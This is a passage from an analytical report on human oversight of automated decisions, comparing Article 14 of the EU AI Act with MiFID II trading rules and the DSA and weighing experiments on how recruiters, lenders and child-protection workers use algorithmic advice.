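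The case that the AI Act and the DSA share a source is strongest for the power to override. The expert group relied openly on Article 22 of the GDPR, and Article 20 of the DSA repeats its key word by banning decisions taken "solely" by automated means. The Commission also proposed the DSA and the AI Act four months apart. But the DSA lets the affected user start a review, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act gives the power to override to the deployer's staff, who may never learn that anyone objects.

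### Neither trading nor moderation is on the high-risk list

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because it is part of a product already covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III. The Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market would be high-risk, as Laux and Ruschemeier note.

The law firm Cuatrecasas sets out the eight areas in Annex III:

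- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential public and private services
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

According to Modulos, which sells compliance software, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list as exhaustive. Only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out.

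ESMA confirmed in its February 2026 briefing that the Act's high-risk list currently excludes AI-based algorithmic trading, though the list is reviewed every year. Azzutti attributes the exclusion to the Act's focus on protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas the risks of trading are economic. Some legal scholars consider this focus too narrow, because a financial crisis can also do serious harm to society.

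If a trading firm's software meets the Act's definition of an AI system, ESMA expects the firm to include any resulting duties in its existing governance arrangements under RTS 6. For example, people who deal directly with a program, such as clients who place orders through a chatbot, may have to be told that they are talking to a machine.

Content moderation is not on the list either. The nearest entry covers AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote, as explained in *Intentionality Unlocked* by the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), a network of organisations that support democracy. If a classifier mistakenly removed thousands of posts supporting one candidate, it might affect the result, but the entry would probably not apply because the platform designed the classifier to enforce its rules. EPD's *Guidelines on High Risk AI systems* (2026) criticises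 the intent requirement because it leaves out almost every system that could affect an election. Even software that targets political advertisements at particular voters hardly fits the definition.

Article 14 therefore does not govern trading firms, which remain under MiFID II, or platforms, which remain under the DSA. These two sectors have the longest experience of overseeing automated decisions.

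### When a human decision-maker changes the classification

Cuatrecasas says that adding a person to the process does not by itself take a system off the high-risk list. ESMA takes the same view of a trader who clicks to approve an algorithm's order. But Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk. One ground for exemption covers a system that is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.

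Laux and Ruschemeier object that the person may defer to the software anyway. If a teacher marks an exam and then changes every mark that a program flags as unusual, the program is in effect setting those marks. The provider decides whether the exception applies, and no authority checks this before the system goes on sale. If the provider is wrong, none of Article 14 applies, including the part on automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that providers should have to consider automation bias before they claim the exception.

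### Banks and other financial firms

Azzutti notes in the 2026 paper on MiFID II that a bank's trading algorithm is not high-risk under the AI Act, but a program the same bank uses to assess whether people can repay a loan is.

The Act adapts some of its duties to banks and other financial institutions, which must already follow detailed governance rules. Under Article 26(5), a bank meets its duty to monitor a high-risk system if it complies with the governance rules in financial services law. Article 17(4) applies a similar rule to most of the quality management duties of a bank that builds its own system. Under Article 74(6), the national financial supervisor normally enforces the Act where the system is directly connected with financial services. These provisions avoid duplicate procedures, but a bank must still choose competent overseers, such as loan officers who can question a credit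 score, and let them overrule the system.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a bank could fully comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. They rely on the SCHUFA judgment, in which the Court of Justice looked at how heavily a lender relied on a score. A loan officer might have training and a working override button but follow the score in nearly every case. The officer's power to override may satisfy the AI Act, but the bank may still need one of the GDPR's three exceptions. The GDPR test comes closer to checking whether people use their authority, because it considers what decided the loan as well as what the officer was allowed to do.

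### The delay to 2027 and 2028

Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, says the delay is meant to give time to establish technical standards, guidelines and national authorities.

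Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, says the duty to report serious incidents starts on the same dates. Until then, this duty does not require anyone to tell the authorities when a person fails to stop a harmful system. Anyone judging Article 14 has only its text as evidence, whereas trading rules have a record of investigations and penalties and the DSA has millions of complaints.

The delay does give the people writing the technical standards more time to use that experience. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. A standard could therefore define "effectively overseen" in terms a company can test.

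### Whether the AI Act is stricter than MiFID II

Azzutti compares the two laws on five subjects and finds the AI Act more prescriptive overall.

| Subject | AI Act, high-risk systems | MiFID II and RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Covers the system's whole life and accepts some remaining risk | Requires controls before, during and after trading; no level of market manipulation is acceptable |
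| Data | Training data must be relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible | Little on the data used to build an algorithm |
| Documentation | A detailed file on design, purpose and risk controls | Information that the authority can request, without a detailed format for AI |
| Transparency | Instructions that help the deployer interpret results | Enough understanding within the firm to comply |
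| Human oversight | Ability to understand, interpret, override and stop | Monitoring, alerts and a kill switch |

Azzutti recommends the AI Act as a model for regulating the riskiest trading systems, but opposes putting all AI trading on the high-risk list. The systems differ too much in risk, the cost could drive smaller firms out of the market, and supervisors have too few staff to examine them all. Regulators could instead grade each system by how it learns, what it can do in the market and how much harm it could cause. A program that only forecasts prices for a trader would then face lighter duties than one that learns its own strategy and sends the orders.

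The finding that the AI Act is more detailed holds for information about a system, but holds less well for emergencies. Article 14 has no equivalent of the RTS 6 deadline for alerts, its independent second monitor or its list of pre-trade controls. A trading firm that followed Article 14 instead of RTS 6 would have better documents but weaker protection against a runaway algorithm.

More documentation also helps only if it shows what the system lacks. Knight Capital's written description of its controls did not show that the router lacked an automatic stop. The documentation required by the AI Act would help a deployer that buys software from someone else, as some trading firms do. It would help less at a firm that builds its own algorithms, which already employs the people who know how they work.

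Azzutti also claims that the Act's risk management rules are "largely modelled after Article 17 of MiFID II". Product safety law is a closer match. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices describes risk management as a "continuous iterative process" throughout a device's lifecycle, and Article 9 of the AI Act uses the same phrase about AI systems. Article 17 of MiFID II does not contain it. This is only one phrase, but it is more specific evidence than the fact that the AI Act and MiFID II both require companies to control risk.

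### A duty to remain aware of automation bias

Article 14 goes further than the trading rules or the DSA by naming automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe it is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They could not establish why the drafters chose only this bias. An opinion of the European Parliament had warned that people might trust AI more than their own judgement and lose the chance to practise their skills, but the final Act does not repeat that explanation.

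Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that the duty falls on the wrong company, or at least on too few. The provider has to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but the deployer controls many of its causes, including workload, training, tiredness and whether people have to answer for their decisions. A provider can design a clear screen and write a warning, but it cannot stop an employer from giving one recruiter 500 applications a day. Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers share the duty, because Article 26 requires competent and trained overseers, and competence should include knowing about the bias. Article 26 does not mention the bias, though, so a deployer could dispute this reading.

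They also fear that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice, and argue that this would not be enough because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. The Citigroup trader clicked through a warning that contained the right number, so a general reminder that software can be wrong seems unlikely to do better.

Proving a breach would be hard. One bad decision rarely shows that someone deferred to a machine, so an investigator would need many decisions, or time stamps showing that the person approved results too fast to have read them. The correct decision may also be unclear. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring program whose provider considers results potentially unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. The program selects three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. A recruiter who accepts the result may have trusted the program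 too much, or may have compared the applicants and agreed with it. Selecting one more woman would raise the ratio to 100%, so in such a small group the 75% ratio is weak evidence either way.

The authors propose that technical standards refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, including biases other than automation bias. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses in the meantime. The proposal is weak because the research is unsettled, as they acknowledge. A small provider might not know which of the conflicting studies to follow, and a standard that changed with every new finding would be hard to enforce.

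Fighting one bias can also strengthen its opposite. Suppose a program makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. A recruiter who accepts every decision leaves all 50 mistakes in place. Another recruiter, suspicious after repeated warnings, corrects 40 of them but also reverses 100 good decisions, which leaves 110 wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have been willing to accept some human error to keep decisions from shifting to machines. That would preserve the recruiter's authority but harm the applicants the recruiter wrongly turned down.

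### Limits that do not wait for a person

Only an automatic block could have kept Knight Capital within its own limit, because a stop button would have been too slow. The AI Act's drafters knew of automatic limits, which the White Paper had listed as its fourth form of oversight. The idea remains in Recital 73, part of the Act's introductory explanation, which refers to built-in operational constraints that the system cannot override (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

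Article 14 does not list such constraints among the things a provider must supply. It allows the provider to build in safeguards where technically feasible, and the Act's separate risk management duty could lead a provider to choose an automatic limit. But the recital describing these constraints creates no duty of its own. The constraints are also narrower than a hard block under ESMA's standard, because they would prevent the software from exceeding a limit but would not prevent an employee from raising it.

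The gap matters most for fast systems. Annex III includes software that serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, where a fault could spread before an operator reacted. Slower systems could also use limits. If a benefits agency's program normally issues 50 fraud accusations a day, the agency could make it pause at 200 until someone has checked a sample, much as RTS 6 requires trading systems to switch off a strategy that has run too many times. The pause would give staff a reason to look for a fault before thousands of people lost their benefits.

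However, an automatic limit works only when there is something to count. A hiring program that unfairly rejects older applicants may still reject a normal number of people each day. A cap on daily rejections would miss this, but a person comparing results across age groups might notice it. Article 14's emphasis on understanding and interpretation is better suited to that kind of error than most of the trading rules are.

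The Act also has no rule on how much time an overseer must have. Article 14's requirement that people can "effectively" oversee a system presumably rules out a review that ends before the person has read anything. A technical standard could require providers to measure how long trained people need to find typical errors, and to tell deployers the result. If recruiters needed four minutes for each application, an employer that allowed 30 seconds would struggle to claim that its oversight was effective.

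The drafters took little from the DSA's complaint system. The many reversals under that system suggest that the people affected can identify decisions worth reviewing. A rejected job applicant may know that the program mistook two years of parental leave for unemployment, while the recruiter sees only a low score. Article 86 of the AI Act gives some affected people a right to an explanation of the decision but does not require the employer to reconsider it. The GDPR's right to human intervention covers only certain decisions that count as fully automated. An applicant whose case falls outside that right has to rely on the recruiter to notice the mistake.

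## Three arguments about human oversight rules, and the experiments that test them

Article 14 of the AI Act relies on an employee to notice when software is wrong. Researchers have tested how well recruiters, lenders and child protection workers use advice from software, and their results bear on three arguments about oversight rules. The first is that the rules fail and make bad systems look acceptable. The second is that people gained control when they stopped approving individual decisions and began setting limits and checking samples. The third is that regulators and courts keep people in charge even where the operator can't.

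### Rules that fail and make bad systems acceptable

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Green found that they assume, without evidence, that people can do this effectively. Together with the work of Madeleine Elish on who gets blamed for accidents, Green's criticism supports the following argument:

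1. People cannot reliably correct an algorithm's mistakes.
2. A rule that requires a human overseer still persuades officials and the public to accept algorithms they would otherwise reject or repair.
3. When such an algorithm causes harm, the overseer takes the blame, so the people who designed or bought it have less reason to fix it.
4. The rule therefore leaves people worse protected than they would be without it.

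### How recruiters and lenders used AI advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested how well professionals correct software. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, first asked 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants did a five-minute stand-in for a job, adding up sets of four numbers. They also received a loan of experimental money that tripled in value, and decided how much to pay back.

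The researchers then trained programs to predict who would do well. A "generic" program used six facts about each applicant, including gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" program left out gender and nationality.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of these participants, 474 had advice from the fair program, 477 had advice from the generic program, and 460 had no advice. The researchers paid participants according to how well a chosen applicant had done, and told those using the generic program that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

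The professionals followed both programs at the same low rate. Even when the software rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most of them would have earned more by always following either program.

The advice still changed who participants chose. Without it, they favoured women and Germans. Those with the fair program no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. Those with the generic program discriminated against women and Italians.

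These professionals could overrule the software and did so constantly, but they did not overrule the discriminatory program more than the fair one. The researchers concluded that the problem was algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

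Overruling software reduces errors only if it falls mostly on the wrong answers. Take a yes-or-no decision that software gets right with probability *a*. Suppose a reviewer rejects a share *c* of its wrong answers and a share *f* of its right ones. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

*c* / *f* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

If the software is right 92% of the time, reviewers must be 11.5 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one just to catch as many errors as they introduce. If it is right 99% of the time, they must be 99 times as likely. Reviewers can therefore help poor software more easily than good software, unless the errors they catch are much more serious than the ones they introduce. The generic lending program scored about 92%, but the researchers had no separate data to test it on, so its true accuracy may have been lower.

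### When people copied the software

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found much more copying. Their 528 participants completed 1,526 hiring tasks. In each task, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three people to interview. Names and memberships signalled each candidate's race, and the researchers had picked work histories of similar quality.

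Participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates when they had no advice or unbiased advice. When a simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. This happened whether the bias matched common stereotypes about race and status or contradicted them.

The two experiments differ in ways that may explain the results. Wilson's candidates were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by letting the software break the tie. The applicants in the European study differed in education, income and interview score, which gave the professionals reasons to disagree. The professionals had also stated their preferences before seeing any advice, which may have made them more likely to stick to those preferences.

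Article 14 depends on people being able to filter out the software's bias and keep the rest of its advice, but neither experiment found people who did this.

### A trial in child protection

The best evidence against Green's pessimism comes from *Better Together?* (2025), a randomised controlled trial in child protection with a sample of 4,681. Some workers received an algorithm's assessment while deciding which cases to investigate. Access to the algorithm cut hospital admissions for child injuries by 21% and also reduced the authorities' surveillance of Black children.

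The workers shifted investigations towards children at greater risk of harm, but they did not follow the algorithm mechanically. Notes from their discussions suggest that the algorithm drew their attention to information that complemented its prediction.

The trial measured real harm to children, whereas the hiring experiments measured choices in a simulation. But it compared workers with and without the algorithm, so it mainly shows that the algorithm helped the workers. The researchers also estimated, from simulated comparisons rather than the trial itself, that workers and the algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone.

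These workers also made the decision themselves, with the algorithm's prediction as one piece of evidence. An overseer, such as a recruiter checking a list of rejections that software has drawn up, starts from the software's answer and has to find a reason to change it.

### What helps people correct software

In the hiring experiment, some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link a group with an idea such as high status. Taking the test led them to select 13% more candidates who did not fit the stereotype. Experience with hiring or with AI did not help. Participants' opinion of the advice affected how they used it, but in some conditions even people who thought it was poor followed its bias.

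Explanations work less well than their popularity suggests. The Joint Research Centre's software showed how each fact about an applicant had affected the grade, but participants still did not resist the discriminatory program. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. The two studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025) also show how hard it is to help people who know that an AI is usually but not always right.

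Short experiments may also miss how people change with experience. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations, then drifted back to their old habits. A study of only the first few months could have found that the judges followed the tool and missed their later return to independent decisions.

A broader weakness is that few researchers observe overseers at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, notes that most research on oversight is either theoretical or uses artificial checking tasks. A professional might do better than a volunteer with four minutes if they have colleagues to ask and weeks of feedback, or worse if they have 200 files to clear by the evening.

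This evidence supports the claim that people usually don't correct algorithms when they are given finished recommendations and are never told which ones were wrong, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that people can't correct them.

### Whether an overseer makes a bad system acceptable

Green's claim about acceptance rests on cases such as *State v. Loomis* (2016). Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider a company's secret risk score at sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The court could approve a doubtful tool because a judge formally remained in charge. If judges rely on the score anyway, the condition did more to keep the tool in use than to protect the defendant.

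One objection is that the court might have allowed the score anyway. A survey of what lawmakers wrote in 41 policies can't show what agencies would have done without them. Green could plausibly reply that officials would not keep pointing to the human overseer if it did nothing to win people over, but the reasons officials give for a decision are not always what caused it.

This is the weakest step in the argument because no experiment described here tests it. Researchers could compare agencies that must appoint overseers with similar agencies that don't have to. If the agencies required to appoint overseers rejected or repaired faulty algorithms at least as often as the others, the claim that oversight rules make bad systems acceptable would be wrong.

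### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of an automated system can instead protect the technology's reputation, by taking the blame for a failure over which the operator had only limited control.

In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly manually. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The stall warning then became misleading. It stopped when the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading, and sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

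Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced those on this plane. US news coverage concentrated on the pilots. Elish thinks US regulations encourage this focus. They make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and an autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, the software has still worked as certified, so the failure is treated as the pilot's alone.

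The operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant were in a similar position in 1979. They shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they believed it had too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so they had to infer it from a different tank. Two weeks later, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident mainly on human error.

Sometimes people blame the machine or its manufacturer instead of the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its screen indicated that it had not delivered the dose, so technicians delivered it again. Press reports blamed the computer, and the manufacturer faced numerous lawsuits. Elish gives two reasons: the public heard about the accidents almost two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault,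 and the technicians had no way to see that anything was wrong.

Citigroup and Knight Capital are also counterexamples, since regulators punished the firms. Elish could answer that the article is about how the public assigns blame soon after an accident, not about legal liability. But the argument against oversight rules holds only if the people who designed or bought the system escape the consequences, and that depends on whom the law makes responsible. The market access rule, for example, puts the duty on the broker rather than on the employee at the screen.

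### Whether people gained control by moving away from single decisions

A recruiter who overrules a hiring program changes the result for one applicant. An engineer who removes a variable from the program changes it for everyone. Supporters of relocated authority can build on this difference:

1. One decision about a system's design or limits affects more outcomes than many decisions on single cases.
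2. People who see many results can find patterns that a reviewer of single cases would miss.
3. They use what they find to change the system.
4. People in these roles therefore control more than people who approve individual decisions.

The Joint Research Centre's experiment lets us compare the two kinds of control. Professionals who could overrule the generic program still discriminated against women. Deleting two variables removed that effect but lowered the program's accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5% for lending and from 91.3% to 84.5% for hiring.

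One objection is that reach doesn't guarantee designers control, because the people who use a program can undo what its designers achieved. The fair program ignored nationality, but the professionals who used it still favoured Germans. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the overrides as well as the software. This only partly answers the objection, because someone then has to oversee the overseers, but it does shift attention further from single decisions to the pattern they form.

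People who look at many results have the clearest advantage in spotting patterns. In one condition that Wilson and colleagues tested, the simulated AI favoured White over Black candidates for high-status jobs in 83.5% of its recommendations, on average. A recruiter who saw two recommendations, both for White candidates, would have little reason for suspicion, because choosing between the two groups by coin toss would produce the same result a quarter of the time. An analyst who saw 100 recommendations would expect about 84 to be for White candidates, a result that coin tosses would produce less than once in a billion attempts.

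Each participant in that experiment saw only two tasks with biased advice. They may have failed to resist it more because people can learn little from two cases than because of human weakness.

But an analyst who studies totals can miss what is unusual about one person. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, found in a case study of lending that human judgement was indispensable in ambiguous cases. The child protection workers also seem to have used information the algorithm's prediction did not capture. Supporters of relocation can accept this and keep individual review for the most serious decisions, as Griffin and Stallman do for users who lose access to a platform.

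The most doubtful premise is that people in these positions act on what they find. They work for the firm, and correcting a fault may cost it money. Staff at Merrill Lynch set limits that were far too high to be useful. One could reply that an outsider can at least inspect a limit, which is a single number, but can't inspect what a reviewer was thinking during 10,000 quick approvals. That makes bad limits easier to discover but doesn't make firms choose good ones.

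An audit could settle the matter for a given industry. It would list the serious error patterns that sampling teams had reported over, say, two years, and check whether the software or its settings changed afterwards. If most of the faults remained, the argument would fail, because authority would have moved to people who do not exercise it.

### Whether authority survives in institutions

An operator who can't correct a system may matter less if someone else can. The argument from institutions has three premises:

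1. Regulators, courts and independent reviewers can punish a firm, reverse its decisions or have the rules changed, whatever its operators can do.
2. They learn about enough of the failures to use these powers.
3. Firms change their systems in response.

If all three are true, people remain in charge of automated systems even when every human check inside the firm is a formality.

The powers exist, but institutions can mistake a formal human role for a real one. The Wisconsin court in *Loomis* accepted a judge's discretion as a safeguard without evidence of how judges use risk scores. In the SCHUFA case, by contrast, the EU's Court of Justice looked past the lender's formal decision to the score behind it. A defender of institutions can reply that the *Loomis* court had the power to rule differently but lacked evidence, and that people could decide differently next time.

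Lawmakers can also rewrite a rule that doesn't work. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the law should regulate automation bias directly as a risk, instead of only requiring awareness of it. They note that the AI Act's criteria for high-risk systems don't include whether a design encourages people to over-rely on the software. Lawmakers could add that criterion without waiting for overseers to improve.

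Institutions are much less certain to find out about failures. A crash or a sudden fall in share prices attracts investigators at once. A hiring program that rejects too many women causes no such event, and each applicant sees only their own rejection. Even though the Therac-25 injured people, nearly two years passed between the first overdose and the news reports. At Three Mile Island, the filters had caused trouble for weeks before the accident, but managers chose not to shut down the reactor. An official at the nuclear regulator had already described valve maintenance in nuclear plants as overlooked and under-regulated.

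Green tries to solve this by involving institutions earlier. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then have to review and approve the plan through a democratic process. In a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, Walter (2023) similarly recommends that, under the AI Act, authorities test human oversight and nobody rely on it where tests find that it fails to prevent harm or makes harm worse.

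Both proposals would replace an assumption with a measurement. An agency that uses a hiring program could count the good decisions that its recruiters wrongly reverse, and could plant errors, as in the earlier example of the trader who never refuses an order. But recruiters who know about the test may take more care than usual, and their workload may double a year later, so the test would have to continue after approval, with the agency's own staff and normal deadlines.

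Firms respond to institutions at least sometimes. Merrill Lynch cut its limits after the SEC began to investigate. Meta's handling of scam advertisements is evidence that firms sometimes don't respond, if the Commission's preliminary finding stands. These cases can't show how often firms respond, because they include only failures that a regulator already knew about.

For that reason, the most doubtful premise is that institutions learn about enough failures. Independent experts could test it by re-examining a random sample of automated decisions in several sectors, some with an active regulator and some without. They would look for serious errors that follow a pattern, such as the rejection of qualified women. If these errors were as common in sectors with an active regulator as in those without, and the regulators had known about few of them, institutions would lack the information they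 need to use their authority to correct these systems.
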